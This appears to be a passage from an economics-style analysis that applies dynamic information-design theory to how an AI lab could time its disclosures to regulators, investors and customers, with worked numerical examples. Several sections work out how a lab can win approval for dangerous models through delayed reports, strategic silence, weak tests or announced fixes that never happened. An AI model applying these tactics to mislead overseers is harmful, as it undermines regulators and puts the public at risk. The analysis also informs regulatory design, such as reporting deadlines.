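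The most valuable promise is full disclosure, after which the regulator always decides correctly. The regulator would wait up to four periods for that, because 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.6. Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020) prove a general version of this in *Persuading the Principal to Wait*. When the sender wants a decision-maker to hold off and can commit to future disclosures, it does best by promising to disclose everything after a delay. One of their main examples is a drug company whose product is already on the market while the US Food and Drug Administration considers a recall. The company wants the agency to wait for stronger evidence of harm than the agency would require, and it can influence the agency through the design and timing of further trials.

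The minimal disclosure policy is unsuitable here because it is based only on the current decision, while an observer who can wait also cares about what it will learn later.

A lab usually cares about the final verdict as well as the delay, and the two compete. Suppose the lab promises to report "clear" for every harmless family and for some dangerous ones, with an overall chance q of "clear". The regulator makes a mistake only when it licenses a dangerous family, which happens with probability q − 0.4. It is therefore right with probability 1.4 − q. To make it wait n periods, the lab needs

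1.4 − q ≥ 0.6 + 0.1 × n

so q can be at most 0.8 − 0.1 × n. The chance of a licence falls from 80% with no delay to 40% after four periods, at which point the lab is disclosing everything. Each extra period of sales costs the lab ten percentage points of its chance of a licence. In this example, if a licence is worth more than ten periods of sales, the lab should persuade immediately, and if it is worth less, the lab should delay for as long as it can.

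### Customers who might give up

Promised information can prolong work as well as waiting. A customer who builds a product on a lab's models keeps paying until it finishes the product or quits. *Moving the goalposts* (Ely and Szydlowski, 2020) studies a worker who does not know how long a task will take and a principal who does. Under the principal's best plan, the first disclosure leaves the worker optimistic enough to begin. If the task is long, the worker learns this only when it is close enough to the end to keep going, so it completes a task it would not have started had it known.

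Suppose, for example, that a customer's product will be worth 5 and each month of work costs 1. The work takes three months if the lab's models are very capable and seven if they are not. The customer would refuse to start if it knew the work would take seven months. It initially puts the chance of that at 0.6, which is also too high for it to start. At 0.5 it would be just willing, since 0.5 × (5 − 3) + 0.5 × (5 − 7) = 0. If the lab admits the bad news at the outset in a third of the bad cases, or 20% of all cases, a customer who hears no bad news will lower its estimate to 0.5. In the remaining bad cases, the lab waits two months before admitting it. The customer then has five months of work left on a product worth 5, so it carries on and spends 7 in total.

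This trick works only if the customer cannot judge how much work remains. *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards* (Liu, 2021) instead considers a worker who can see when the task is finished but does not know how much finishing it will pay. In that case, a single disclosure at the start is often the best plan, even though the worker looks ahead. If the passing of time gives the worker no information about the reward, delaying disclosure helps only a principal who is less patient than the worker. Delay keeps the worker going for a while whatever the reward is, but makes quitting more likely afterwards, and an impatient principal cares more about the early gain. Such a principal should withhold all information for as long as the worker will keep working without it, then disclose everything.

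The answer changes if well-paid tasks tend to finish sooner, because each month without success then discourages the worker by suggesting a poor reward. Liu finds that later disclosure helps even a patient principal in this case, because the principal can tell a worker who is about to quit a good task that it is good. This matters for a lab that has promised customers a capability that keeps failing to appear in practice. The effect of one encouraging announcement at the start would wear off, so the lab would have to plan for another.

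### When the lab wants a quick decision

Promising more information can hurt a lab that wants an irreversible decision in its favour now, such as permission to publish a model's weights, because a sensible regulator would wait for the new findings before allowing something it could not undo. Orlov and colleagues find that when the sender can commit to a disclosure plan, for some values of their model's parameters its best plan is to make a single imprecise disclosure at the start, designed to maximise the chance of immediate action, and to promise to disclose nothing afterwards.

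Au (2015), in *Dynamic information disclosure*, reaches a similar conclusion for an observer who has some private information. Au calls information vertical if, as Whitmeyer (2018) explains in *Dynamic Competitive Persuasion*, the observer gains more from acting the higher the state is. In that case, a committed sender can do no better than to make all its disclosures at once. With horizontal information, Au finds that the sender often benefits from disclosing in sequence.

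Danger is a vertical attribute for a regulator, who always prefers to approve a safer model. A model's style or specialisation may be closer to horizontal, because a feature that one customer values can be a drawback for another. On this reading, a committed lab seeking a quick decision should disclose weapons capability in one brief, final announcement, but might reveal other features over several announcements to find out which customers want what.

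### Fixed dates, random dates and suspense

In the waiting example, the lab could promise to reveal everything after exactly four periods, or to reveal everything with a 1/4 chance in each period. The average wait is four periods in both cases, and the regulator is only just willing to accept either promise. The lab's choice should depend on its attitude to timing risk.

A lab is averse to timing risk if it prefers a wait of known length to a random wait with the same average. An example is a lab that needs its model on sale until a funding round closes and gains little after that. *Attention Capture* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2022) shows that full disclosure at one fixed date is best for the sender when each further period of delay is worth less to it than the last. If each further period is worth more, the sender does best by disclosing at a random time, with a constant chance per period.

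*Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2024; revised June 2026) extends the analysis to senders who care about both what the observer decides and when. The method again uses a concave envelope, but the underlying curve now includes a time-varying term that accounts for keeping the observer willing to wait. With two states and two actions, the best plan can have two stages. The sender first creates suspense by releasing inconclusive news that swings the observer's belief back and forth across its cutoff. In the second stage, conclusive news may arrive at any moment.

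Two periods of the waiting example show how suspense works. After the first period, the lab publishes an inconclusive result that moves the regulator's belief from 0.6 to either 0.8 or 0.4, with equal probability. After the second, it publishes a result that moves the belief to either 1 or 1/3. A belief of 0.8 has a 70% chance of moving to 1, and a belief of 0.4 has a 10% chance.

| Belief after one period | Chance of being right if the regulator decides now | Chance of being right if it waits | Gain from waiting, after the cost of 0.1 |
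|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (leaning towards a ban) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.4 (leaning towards a licence) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |

The regulator is indifferent about waiting at every point. It grants a licence 60% of the time, which is the highest rate the lab can achieve with a two-period delay.

A committed lab could reach the same outcome without the hint by saying nothing after the first period and publishing only the final result after the second. But halfway through, the regulator would then still expect one more payment of 0.1 to raise its chance of being right from 0.6 to 0.8. With the hint, the regulator gets part of that benefit early, which matters if the lab might otherwise be tempted to break its promise.

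The paper's general theorems connect suspense to timing risk for any number of states and actions. If both sides' payoffs make them welcome timing risk, the best plan has no suspense, and the sender only needs to tell the observer when to stop waiting. If both are averse to timing risk and the best plan involves any initial delay, interim hints are useful, and all decisions fall within a limited window after a period in which nobody decides.

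Ordinary discounting can make a lab either welcome or dislike timing risk. If the lab wants a licence that is worth less the later it comes, and the regulator discounts its own payoff in the same way, both welcome timing risk and the lab should give no hints. A lab that wants to delay an eventual ban is averse to timing risk, because each further period of delay is worth less to it than the last. Releasing a series of suggestive partial findings would make more sense for that lab, or for one with a particular date in mind.

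In the same paper, Koh and colleagues predict which kind of conclusive news a sender will look for. They use the example of a prosecutor in a high-profile trial, where a conviction becomes more valuable as publicity grows. This prosecutor does best to search for conclusive proof of innocence. The trial ends early in acquittal if the proof turns up, and otherwise ends late in conviction. When delay makes a conviction relatively less valuable, the prosecutor should search for proof of guilt instead.

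If a lab's market is growing, so that a late licence is worth more than an early one, the theory suggests that the lab should promise to publish any conclusive proof of danger as soon as it appears. The longer the lab then stayed silent, the more reassured the regulator would be. Under the opposite plan, the lab would search for conclusive proof of safety, which is much harder to find. Labs may therefore lean towards the first plan even when the theory favours the second.

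### When silence points to the extremes

So far the state has had two values, but capability can also vary by degree. Koh and colleagues study this case using the example of a central bank that knows how strong the economy is and an investor who chooses between a risky asset and a safe one. The bank wants the investor to hold off when the economy is overheating and to hurry when it is weak.

The bank's best policy is what the paper calls dynamic tail-censorship. At each moment, the bank reveals the state only if it lies within a middle range, and this range widens over time. The longer the bank stays silent, the more likely the state is to be at one extreme or the other. Just telling the investor to wait wouldn't work, because that would reveal that the economy is strong, and the investor would then have no reason to wait.

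For example, a lab might do this with a capability score that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. It discloses the score at the first release only if it is between 40 and 60, at the second only if it is between 30 and 70, and at the third only if it is between 20 and 80. If the lab discloses nothing, the chance that the score is below 20 or above 80 rises from 40% to 50% after the first release, 67% after the second and 100% after the third. These ranges are invented, whereas in the theorem they follow from the investor's impatience and the spread of possible states, but the direction of the effect is the same.

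The paper cites the US Federal Reserve as evidence that institutions behave this way. The Federal Reserve published no economic projections in March 2020, at the onset of COVID-19, and only partly resumed them in June. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the Federal Reserve may not have known what to project, and the theory concerns a sender that knows the state or can find it out.

The result also depends on the bank wanting delay in some states and haste in others, whereas a lab may want its regulator to wait whatever the truth is. For such a sender, Koh and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the upper limit of the range would stay fixed while the lower limit fell. Low scores would come out one after another, and a long silence would suggest only a high score. An observer therefore needs some idea of what the lab wants to tell whether several releases without a score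 suggest an extreme score in either direction or a high one that the lab would rather not discuss.

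## When capability rises from release to release

If each model may be more capable than the last, a lab's reassurances to the regulator go out of date, and the lab has to decide when to renew them. If capability were fixed, the lab could settle the regulator's belief once and then disclose nothing more.

Suppose a lab plans five releases. If no earlier model has crossed the danger threshold, each new model has a 0.2 chance of crossing it. Once one model has crossed, all later models are above the threshold too. The regulator knows the 0.2 chance, decides about each release separately and keeps its cutoff of 0.4. The numbers are invented, but the method for solving the problem comes from published theory.

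The chance that no model has crossed by release n is 0.8^n. If the lab discloses nothing, the regulator's belief is therefore 0.2 at the first release, then 0.36, 0.488, 0.590 and 0.672. It approves the first two releases and restricts the other three. More generally, if the regulator's belief is q after one release, its belief just before the next disclosure is

φ(q) = q + 0.2 × (1 − q)

Economists call this movement drift.

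### Why the lab starts with silence

A disclosure affects the lab's chance of approval now and also the belief that the regulator carries into the next release. Renault and colleagues combine the two effects in a dynamic programming equation, which defines the value of the best plan today in terms of the value of the best plan tomorrow. For the lab it is

V(p) = the largest value of (1 − δ) × (chance that q is at most 0.4) + δ × (average of V(φ(q))), over all spreads of beliefs q that average p

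Here p is the regulator's belief before the disclosure, q is its belief afterwards, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the lab puts on the future. V(p) is the highest long-run approval rate the lab can get starting from belief p.

The curve V must be concave. When the regulator's belief is 0.3, the lab can make a disclosure that moves it to 0.1 or 0.5 with equal probability and then follow the best plan from there. So V(0.3) is at least the average of V(0.1) and V(0.5), and the same argument works for any other mixture. Since φ is a straight line, the future term in the equation is concave too, so spreading out the regulator's beliefs can never raise that term's average.

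Disclosure can therefore help the lab only by winning approval now, so the lab does best to stay silent whenever the belief is 0.4 or less.

Above the cutoff, the two terms conflict. Renault and colleagues prove that when there are two states, the minimal disclosure policy, which is based only on the current release, is the best plan for any starting belief and any value of δ. A lab that knows the observer's current belief can apply this policy without knowing δ or the rate of progress.

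Their proof covers states that can move in both directions, even if only rarely, so it narrowly excludes a capability that can switch on but never off. A short direct proof covers that case for the five releases.

### The plan for five releases

The lab says nothing at the first two releases. At the third, the regulator's belief would be 0.488, so the lab has to move it to either 0.4 or 1:

0.4 × q + 1 × (1 − q) = 0.488

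This gives q = 0.853. Out of 1,000 labs in this position, 488 would have crossed the threshold by release 3. The plan flags 147 of them, or about 30%. The regulator approves the other 853 models, of which 341 (40%) are dangerous.

By release 4, the regulator's belief that an unflagged lab has crossed the threshold has risen from 0.4 to 0.52. To bring it back to 0.4, the lab must reveal about 38% of the crossings it has not yet disclosed, and it does the same at release 5. The lab never has to say "clear", because the regulator knows the plan and hearing nothing has the same effect.

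| Release | Chance of having crossed | Approval with no disclosure | With full disclosure | With minimal disclosure | With each result two releases late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 1 | 0.800 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 1 | 0.640 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0 | 0.512 | 0.853 | 0.800 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0 | 0.410 | 0.683 | 0.640 |
| 5 | 0.672 | 0 | 0.328 | 0.546 | 0.512 |
| Expected approvals | | 2 | 2.69 | 4.08 | 3.95 |

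No plan can beat 4.08. Whenever the regulator approves, it must give a probability of at least 0.6 to the model's not having crossed. If it approves release n with probability a, its average probability of "not crossed" at that release is therefore at least 0.6 × a. But whatever the lab discloses, this average has to equal the true chance, 0.8^n. So

a ≤ 0.8^n ÷ 0.6

At the first two releases the right-hand side is above 1, so the limit is certain approval. At the other three it is 0.853, 0.683 and 0.546, which are the approval rates that minimal disclosure achieves. Because minimal disclosure reaches the limit at every release, it is the best plan however patient the lab is.

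A one-off disclosure, the best plan for a fixed capability, does poorly here. If the lab disclosed at release 3 and never again, the belief would drift above the cutoff by release 4, and the lab would average only 2.85 approvals.

The faster capability rises, the sooner the lab has to start disclosing. With a 0.1 chance of crossing per release, it could say nothing for four releases, and with a 0.3 chance, for only one. If the chance were above 0.4, it would have to start disclosing at release 1. Once disclosure has begun, a lab with a clean record is as likely to raise a flag at any release as it is to cross, a 0.2 chance here, but the warnings come late.

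### Reporting late

*Beeps* (Ely, 2017) contains the best-known model of a state that can switch on but not off. In the paper, a principal watches a changing state and sends messages to an agent who acts on them. The online appendix (Ely, 2016) works through the example of an office worker who stops to check for email once the probability that some has arrived passes a cutoff. The principal wants the worker to keep working and controls when the computer beeps.

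If the cutoff is 0.4 and emails arrive at random, the worker keeps going for 0.51 times the average time between emails when the computer never beeps. That figure rises to 1.0 when the computer beeps for every email, and to 0.8 when it beeps for a randomly chosen half of them, so random suppression is worse than full disclosure.

The best policy is to beep after every email, with a delay of 0.51. For the first 0.51, the worker hears nothing and has no reason to stop. After that, until a beep comes, the worker knows only that no email had arrived 0.51 ago, so the belief stays at exactly 0.4. The worker now keeps going for 1.51 on average, which is the sum of the averages under never beeping and beeping immediately. The delayed beep also follows the minimal disclosure policy, since it moves the worker's belief either to the cutoff or to certainty.

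In the lab's case, the matching delay is 2.29 releases, but a lab that discloses only at releases has to delay by a whole number of them. With a delay of three, the regulator's belief would reach 0.488 at release 3 and it would refuse approval. With a delay of two, the belief after a good report is 0.36, a little lower than it needs to be for approval, so the lab gets 3.95 approvals instead of 4.08. The lab can recover the difference by reporting each crossing two releases late with probability 11/15 and three releases late otherwise.

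The regulator has good reason to prefer the fixed delay of two releases to the lab's best plan. If it loses 3 for each dangerous model it approves and 2 for each harmless model it holds back, its expected loss over the five releases is 4.18 under the lab's best plan, the same as if the lab told it nothing. A fixed delay of two releases reduces that loss to 3.79 and lowers the lab's approvals by only 0.13. A fixed delay of one release reduces the loss to 2.02, but the lab's approvals fall to 3.36. A reporting deadline could therefore help the regulator considerably even if it allowed some delay.

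The best delay can change over time. In another of Ely's examples, the worker stops only when at least two emails are likely to be waiting. For a lab, this might be a danger that requires two separate abilities, such as finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them unaided. At first, the observer must allow time for both abilities to arrive. As time passes without a warning, the observer becomes surer that the first is already present, so the delay has to shrink. With a cutoff of 0.4, it falls from about 1.38 times the average time between arrivals towards 0.51 times.

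The danger may also go away, perhaps because the lab improves its safeguards. Ely shows that the sender's best plan is then the same until the observer learns the bad news, but that the sender can later win the observer back. Suppose a flagged lab has a 0.1 chance of fixing the problem before each new release. By the next release, the regulator's belief that the problem remains has fallen from 1 to 0.9. The lab can lower it to 0.4 one time in six by announcing every real fix and sometimes announcing a fix that hasn't happened, so that only 60% of announced fixes are real. As before, imperfect tests could have the same effect.

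### An investor who wants the capability

Now suppose the observer is an investor who funds the lab at each release if the probability that capability has crossed the threshold is at least 0.4. The rate of progress is still 0.2. The lab can no longer get what it wants at release 1 by staying silent, because the investor's belief is then only 0.2.

The minimal disclosure policy therefore begins immediately. The lab reports "promising" for every model that has crossed and for three in eight of those that have not. This report moves the belief to 0.4, and its absence moves the belief to 0, with each outcome equally likely. The investor funds the lab with probability 0.5.

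If the report is good, the lab never has to disclose again, because drift takes the investor's belief to 0.52 at the next release and higher after that. If the report is bad, the belief falls to 0 and drifts back to 0.2, and the lab issues another report with the same odds. The probability of funding is 0.5 at release 1, then 0.75, 0.875, 0.938 and 0.969, so the lab can expect funding at 4.03 of the five releases on average. Full disclosure would give 2.31, less than the 3 the lab would get by saying nothing.

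The simple proof used for the regulator fails here. Considering release 2 alone, the lab could reach a funding probability of 0.9, but only by disclosing nothing at release 1. Waiting gives up a 0.5 chance of funding at release 1 in return for gains of 0.15 at release 2, 0.075 at release 3 and so on, which total at most 0.3. Working backwards from the last release confirms that no other plan does better.

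The same policy leads the lab to disclose late to the regulator and early to the investor, because the two start on opposite sides of their cutoffs and drift moves them in opposite directions. The regulator starts out approving but grows more worried over time, so findings that the lab saves will be useful later. The investor starts out refusing but will eventually agree even without the lab's findings. Disclosing them can only bring the first funding forward, so the lab gains nothing by saving them.

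*Markovian Persuasion with Two States* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Hernández and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference by speed. When beliefs drift in the sender's favour, repeatedly splitting them brings the observer to a belief that is better for the sender sooner than silence does. In the investor example, the lab goes unfunded for two releases if it stays silent and for one on average if it discloses. When beliefs drift against the sender, they worsen more slowly if the sender stays silent. If the lab had used its plan for the investor on the regulator at release 1, the chance of approval at release 2 would have dropped from 100% to 90%.

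Patience also affects the lab's average payoff differently with the regulator and the investor. According to *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (2025), a sender's average payoff falls as it becomes more patient if the state starts at its long-run frequencies, but patience can help from other starting points. A more patient lab gives more weight to later releases. This lowers its average with the regulator, whose approval rate declines over the releases, and raises its average with the investor, whose funding rate climbs.

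### More than two states, or more than two responses

Minimal disclosure can fail when there are more than two states. In a counterexample from Renault and colleagues, with numbers filled in, a project can be good, slightly bad or very bad. An investor thinks that it has a 2% chance of being good and a 98% chance of being very bad. One part good is enough to outweigh one part very bad or 99 parts slightly bad. Between rounds, any project has a 50% chance of becoming slightly bad.

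The minimal policy mixes the 2% of good cases with an equal share of very bad ones, so the investor invests 4% of the time. The investor then knows that the remaining 96% of projects are very bad, and the advisor has no good cases left to persuade it with later. If the advisor instead says nothing in the first round, the chances become 1% good, 50% slightly bad and 49% very bad. About half of the good cases are then enough to get every slightly bad project funded, and the investor invests just over half the time.

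A lab could be in this position if it had a few excellent safety results and expected new safeguards to turn its serious faults into minor ones. It would do better to save the results for the minor faults than to use them on the serious ones.

Renault and colleagues consider their counterexample fairly extreme. When the state is occasionally redrawn from a fixed distribution, they prove that minimal disclosure is best with any number of states if the observer's initial belief matches the long-run frequencies. That result helps little when capability is rising, because the initial belief is then far from those frequencies. Their other result is more useful because it holds for any initial belief. The best plan may depart from minimal disclosure at first, but it eventually becomes the minimal one.

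Minimal disclosure can also fail when the observer has more than two responses. Suppose a regulator imposes no conditions if it is certain the model is safe, mild conditions if it believes the probability that the model is unsafe is at most 0.5, and restrictions on the release if that probability is higher. Ely solves an example with this structure in which the sender's payoffs from the three responses are 5/4, 1 and 0. In the best plan, the sender first keeps the observer certain of safety for as long as it can, using messages that occasionally raise the belief part of the way to 0.5. After such a rise, the sender stays silent until drift takes the belief to 0.5, and then follows the usual plan.

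If the sender's discount rate equals the state's arrival rate, the partial bad news raises the belief to about 0.27. A minimal policy would raise it to 0.5 and leave the sender no time to stay silent. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues find the same pattern for any finite number of responses when beliefs drift against the sender and each further improvement in the response benefits the sender less. So a lab may disclose mild concerns early to a regulator that can respond by degrees, even though it would hide them from one that could only allow or restrict.

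### Whether observers know the rate of progress

Nobody knows the chance that the next model will cross a given threshold, but ordinary uncertainty about this rate does not change the plan much. Suppose the lab and the regulator agree that the chance per release is either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal probability. If the lab disclosed nothing, the regulator's belief that the threshold had been crossed would be 0.2, 0.35, 0.464, 0.552 and 0.621 over the five releases. The lab still stays silent for two releases, and the same proof gives a maximum of 4.27 approvals. The lab can reach this maximum by disclosing some crossings and nothing about the rate.

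The lab would not want outsiders to establish the true rate of progress before release 1, though. If they did, the lab could expect 4.98 approvals at the slow rate and 3.07 at the fast one, an average of 4.03. A lab therefore has some reason to keep quiet about how fast its capabilities are rising, as well as how high they are.

Disagreement about the rate causes more trouble. If the true rate is 0.2 but the regulator assumes 0.1, the lab can say nothing at the first four releases and win approval each time. By the fourth, the regulator believes the chance of crossing is 34%, but it is actually 59%. An investor who overestimated the rate would be equally easy to persuade. The lab would like regulators to expect slow progress and investors to expect fast progress, so the forecasts that the EU's Code requires from labs are part of the persuasion problem.

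*Learning to Persuade on the Fly* (2021) drops the assumption that either side knows how often each state occurs. The sender starts with only a set of possible distributions. But the model draws each state independently of the earlier ones, so it suits a series of unrelated risks better than a capability that accumulates.

A lab may also be unsure of its own results. Arieli and colleagues point out that when a sender learns gradually, each level of confidence it might reach counts as another state. A lab whose tests could leave it 30%, 50% or 80% sure that its model has crossed the threshold therefore faces more than two states, and the guarantee for minimal disclosure no longer applies.

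### Observers that look ahead

An experienced regulator might approve a doubtful model in return for better information later. This makes no difference in the five-release example, provided the regulator cares equally about all five releases.

Such a regulator can always ignore the lab and take an expected loss of 4.18, so it will accept only arrangements that do at least as well. Under the lab's best offer, the regulator approves every harmless model, which gives the lab 2.69 approvals and adds nothing to the regulator's loss. Each dangerous approval adds 3 to that loss, so the regulator will tolerate at most 4.18 ÷ 3 = 1.39 of them. The total is 4.08 approvals, as before. The lab could get more dangerous models through at release 3 by promising to report more frankly at release 5, but it would lose as many approvals later as it gained.

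Ball (2023), in *Dynamic Information Provision*, mentions that an earlier version of Ely's paper reached the same conclusion for a forward-looking agent, and says the result is special to the case of only two actions. The result also depends on the observer being able to make a new decision each time.

*Dynamic Information Design* (Farhadi and Teneketzis, 2020) studies a single, permanent decision. A detector wants to declare that the state has turned bad as soon as it does, but not before, while the principal wants to delay the declaration. Farhadi and Teneketzis object to Ely's fixed cutoff because how long a sensible detector waits depends on what it expects to hear from the principal. The principal's best plan is to say nothing up to a certain date, give one ambiguous report, and disclose everything from then on.

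Suppose the regulator can permanently ban the lab's models at any of five releases. It loses 1 if it bans too early and 0.5 for each release at which a dangerous model stays on sale. If it expected no information, it would ban at release 2. Under Farhadi and Teneketzis's algorithm, the lab should stay silent for three releases, reveal about 27% of crossings at release 4, and disclose fully at release 5. The models then stay on sale for 4.17 releases on average, compared with 2.69 if the lab always discloses fully and 1 if it never discloses anything.

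Release 2 is the hardest point for the lab, because the regulator would otherwise act then and the promise of later honesty is barely enough to make it wait. The lab's plan resembles the delayed full disclosure that Orlov and colleagues found for decisions an observer can put off. During the first two releases, an outsider could not tell this plan from minimal disclosure, since the lab is silent under both. Later, the lab still hides some crossings under minimal disclosure but hides none under the plan for a permanent decision.

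In a numerical example with 50 periods, Farhadi and Teneketzis's forward-looking plan did 5% to 61% better than the best of three simpler plans, depending on how heavily the detector was penalized for delay.

### When information is the reward

In Ball's model, an observer chooses an action on a continuous scale and wants it to match a state that moves up and down over time. The sender also values accuracy but would like the action to be somewhat higher. Because the sender can see the observer's actions, it can reward higher ones with information. If the observer cared only about the present, such rewards would not work, and the sender would tell the observer everything at all times.

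Ball's two-period example shows the trade-off. Suppose a customer decides at each of two releases how much to spend on a lab's models. The customer wants its spending to match the models' capability, and its loss is the square of any mismatch. The lab wants the customer to spend 4 units more than the matching amount. Between the releases, capability changes by a random amount with a variance of 1, and both sides care equally about the two releases.

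At the second release, the lab has nothing left to bargain for and discloses everything. At the first, it can threaten to withhold that disclosure unless the customer overspends. The less the customer knows, the stronger the threat. Under Ball's formula, the lab leaves the customer with a variance of 3 and asks it to overspend by 2. The customer loses 2 × 2 = 4 by overspending and would lose 3 + 1 = 4 by going uninformed at the second release, so it only just agrees. If the lab had disclosed everything at the first release, it could have asked for an overspend of only 1.

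A customer that knew the exact capability as of three releases ago would have a variance of 3. Ball proves that delayed reports can produce any feasible path of uncertainty. In the full model, which has no last period, the best delay shrinks over time and reaches zero at a finite date. After that the observer is always up to date, but it still biases its action because the sender could stop reporting. If the sender wants only a small bias relative to how fast the state changes, it can report without delay from the start and rely on the threat to stop.

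In Ely's model, by contrast, the delay stays the same as long as the observer faces a simple choice about a single threshold. A shrinking delay alone would not show which model fits a lab, because delays also shrink, though not to zero, when a danger requires two abilities. A better sign would be whether the lab's promptness depends on how the observer has behaved.

The lab's plan is also harder to describe when the observer looks ahead. *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* (2023) proves that when the observer's actions affect what happens next, the best plan generally must depend on the history of the relationship. The lab can summarise that history as a promise, updated over time, about how well the observer will do in future. Two labs with identical models and test results might then disclose different amounts because they had made different promises.

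Ball also solves the case of a state with several parts and finds that the sender reveals them one after another, starting with those that persist least. News about a short-lived fact soon becomes outdated, so disclosing it early reduces the value of later reports only a little. By this logic, a lab bargaining with a large customer or an agency would first disclose current figures for things that change from month to month, such as error rates, and would wait longest to disclose things that change slowly, such as whether its models can help make a weapon.

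## When the lab is not bound to its disclosure plan

The plans for fixed and rising capability all assume that the lab does what it promised, even after a result it dislikes. Commitment can have three levels. A lab could commit to the whole sequence, fixing now what it will test and publish at every later release. It could commit only to the present release, announcing a test and publishing the outcome. Or it could commit to nothing and decide what to publish after seeing its results. Current rules mostly require publication and leave labs much of the choice of tests, so real labs probably have some commitment to the present release, but not full commitment.

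### Committing to one release at a time

Under the minimal disclosure policy, the lab has to commit only to what it will disclose at the present release. In the five-release example, the regulator's belief about an unflagged lab has drifted up to 0.52 by release 4. A lab free to change its plan at that point would choose minimal disclosure again, because Renault and colleagues proved that it is the best plan from any starting belief. If the lab had already flagged its model, no plan could help it.

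The same holds when capability is fixed, since a lab that has made its one disclosure has no reason to disclose more later. Orlov and colleagues say Ely's work shows that long-term commitment is "essentially not valuable" when the observers are a series of short-lived decision-makers.

This argument assumes that the lab knows no more than the regulator when it picks the next test. A lab that privately knew its model had crossed the threshold would want a weaker test than a lab that did not know. In the main model of Orlov and colleagues, the sender learns only from tests whose results it must disclose, so it sometimes prefers to stay ignorant and designs noisy tests with a low chance of finding a problem. When they instead consider a sender that already knows the answer, the same disclosures can still be an equilibrium (neither side would gain by departing from them) if the observer reacts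 reasonably to unexpected tests.

Late reporting is harder to sustain than imperfect testing, even though the two can produce the same approvals. A lab that reports each crossing two or three releases late knows about the crossing in the meantime, and when the report is due, it would rather delay again. This problem doesn't arise when a test misses the crossing, because the lab doesn't know there is anything to report. So a lab that can commit to only one release at a time has some reason to test less thoroughly.

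### Keeping an observer waiting without a long promise

Promises about the future matter more when the observer can wait. In the earlier waiting example, each period of delay reduced the regulator's payoff by 0.1. To keep the regulator waiting for two periods, the lab had to promise a final report that would let the regulator decide correctly 80% of the time, which left the lab a 60% chance of a licence.

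Suppose the lab can commit only one period ahead. After the first period, the regulator cannot recover what it lost by waiting. It would be right 60% of the time if it decided then, so a report that makes it right 70% of the time is enough to keep it waiting one more period. The lab therefore replaces the promised report with a vaguer one, which raises its own chance of getting a licence to 70%. But the regulator can foresee this. It would lose 0.2 by waiting two periods and improve its chance of being right by only 0.1, so it refuses to wait that long.

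The inconclusive hint from the suspense example solves this problem. The hint moves the regulator's belief to either 0.8 or 0.4. In both cases the regulator is only just willing to wait, so it would decide immediately if the lab made the final report any vaguer. Suppose the lab needs the family on sale until a funding round two periods away, and values a licence at less than ten periods of sales. At a belief of 0.4, the lab could get a licence for certain by saying nothing more, but it prefers a 90% chance of a licence with another period of sales, so it keeps its promise voluntarily.

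Koh and colleagues report a general version of this result for irreversible decisions about a fixed state. Whatever the two sides want, the sender can do as well without long-term commitment as with it, provided it can commit to its current test. This requires that the observer never strictly gains from waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo explain that this works because nobody can take information back. Once a hint has made the regulator better able to decide alone, the lab has to offer something worth waiting for.

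The same logic applies to the customer who keeps building on a lab's models. In Ely and Szydlowski's plan, the principal withholds bad news and then reveals it all at once. Koh and colleagues show, in an earlier version of their paper, that a principal with weak commitment does better by revealing the news gradually.

Their result does not cover a changing state under weak commitment. Farhadi and Teneketzis's plan for a lab facing a permanent ban relies on the lab promising full disclosure in later releases, and a lab with rising capability might not be able to make that promise believable.

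Orlov and colleagues find that long-term commitment does matter in their model, where public conditions move at random and each side's strategy depends only on the current situation. In the last period, a sender that strongly prefers delay would reveal just enough to stop the observer from acting. That information is worth nothing to the observer, so in earlier periods the observer acts as though none were coming. The sender can then only release a little information whenever the observer is about to act, which Orlov and colleagues call "pipetting". This looks much like minimal disclosure to a short-sighted observer from outside. But if the two sides' interests are close enough, the sender will want to disclose everything eventually, so its promise to do so is credible.

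A drug company can make its promise more credible by hiring an outside contractor to run its trials. Orlov and colleagues predict that such trials will be more informative on average than in-house ones but will come later. A lab could do something similar by giving an outside evaluator the right to publish.

A lab that wants a quick, irreversible decision has the opposite problem, because it cannot promise to stay quiet. Suppose a regulator is close to letting the lab publish a model's weights. The regulator waits because it expects the lab to release more findings to tip the decision. This makes the lab want to release them sooner, which gives the regulator more reason to wait. In the model of Orlov and colleagues, the sender, here the lab, ends up disclosing everything immediately and can do worse than if it had been unable to disclose anything.

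### When findings are costly to produce and read

Because the regulator gains nothing from Kamenica and Gentzkow's best plan, it has no reason to read the report if doing so takes any effort. A lab that can commit to its report can fix this. In the running example, where the prior probability that the model is dangerous is 0.6, suppose the effort of reading is equivalent to a loss of 0.05. The lab then has to reduce the regulator's expected loss from 0.8 to 0.75, which it can do by identifying dangerous models slightly more often. Its chance of approval falls only from 66.7% to 65%.

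A lab that is less able to commit to a plan may fail to persuade anyone. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2021) studies a sender who can commit only to the test it is currently running. Producing evidence takes time and is costly to both sides, and the observer can stop listening and decide at any time.

If the observer expects little of value, it decides straight away. The sender's best response is then a last attempt to win it over with as little information as possible, which would not have been worth waiting for. If the observer expects plenty of information, a sender that stops providing it gains nothing, because the observer just waits for it to resume. Both patterns are equilibria of the same game, so observers' expectations can matter as much as the lab's findings. As the costs shrink towards zero, the possible outcomes range from the sender's best plan to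 full disclosure, and also include complete failure to persuade.

Che and colleagues also work out which tests the sender would run when persuasion succeeds. If the observer is nearly convinced, the sender looks for conclusive bad news, and the observer grows more confident as none appears. A lab close to approval would therefore search for proof that its model is dangerous. If the observer is very doubtful, the sender may gamble on finding striking good news, although each failure to find it makes the observer more doubtful. A lab with little hope of approval would therefore try for a striking safety result.

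The rules of the approval process can also change the outcome. In an earlier model by Henry and Ottaviani, which Che and colleagues discuss, the sender cannot pause its testing without abandoning its application, so the approver can make it keep testing. The only equilibrium is the one best for the approver.

### What silence reveals when nothing binds the lab

If the lab has promised nothing but cannot fake its findings, silence tends to unravel, as Grossman and Milgrom showed.

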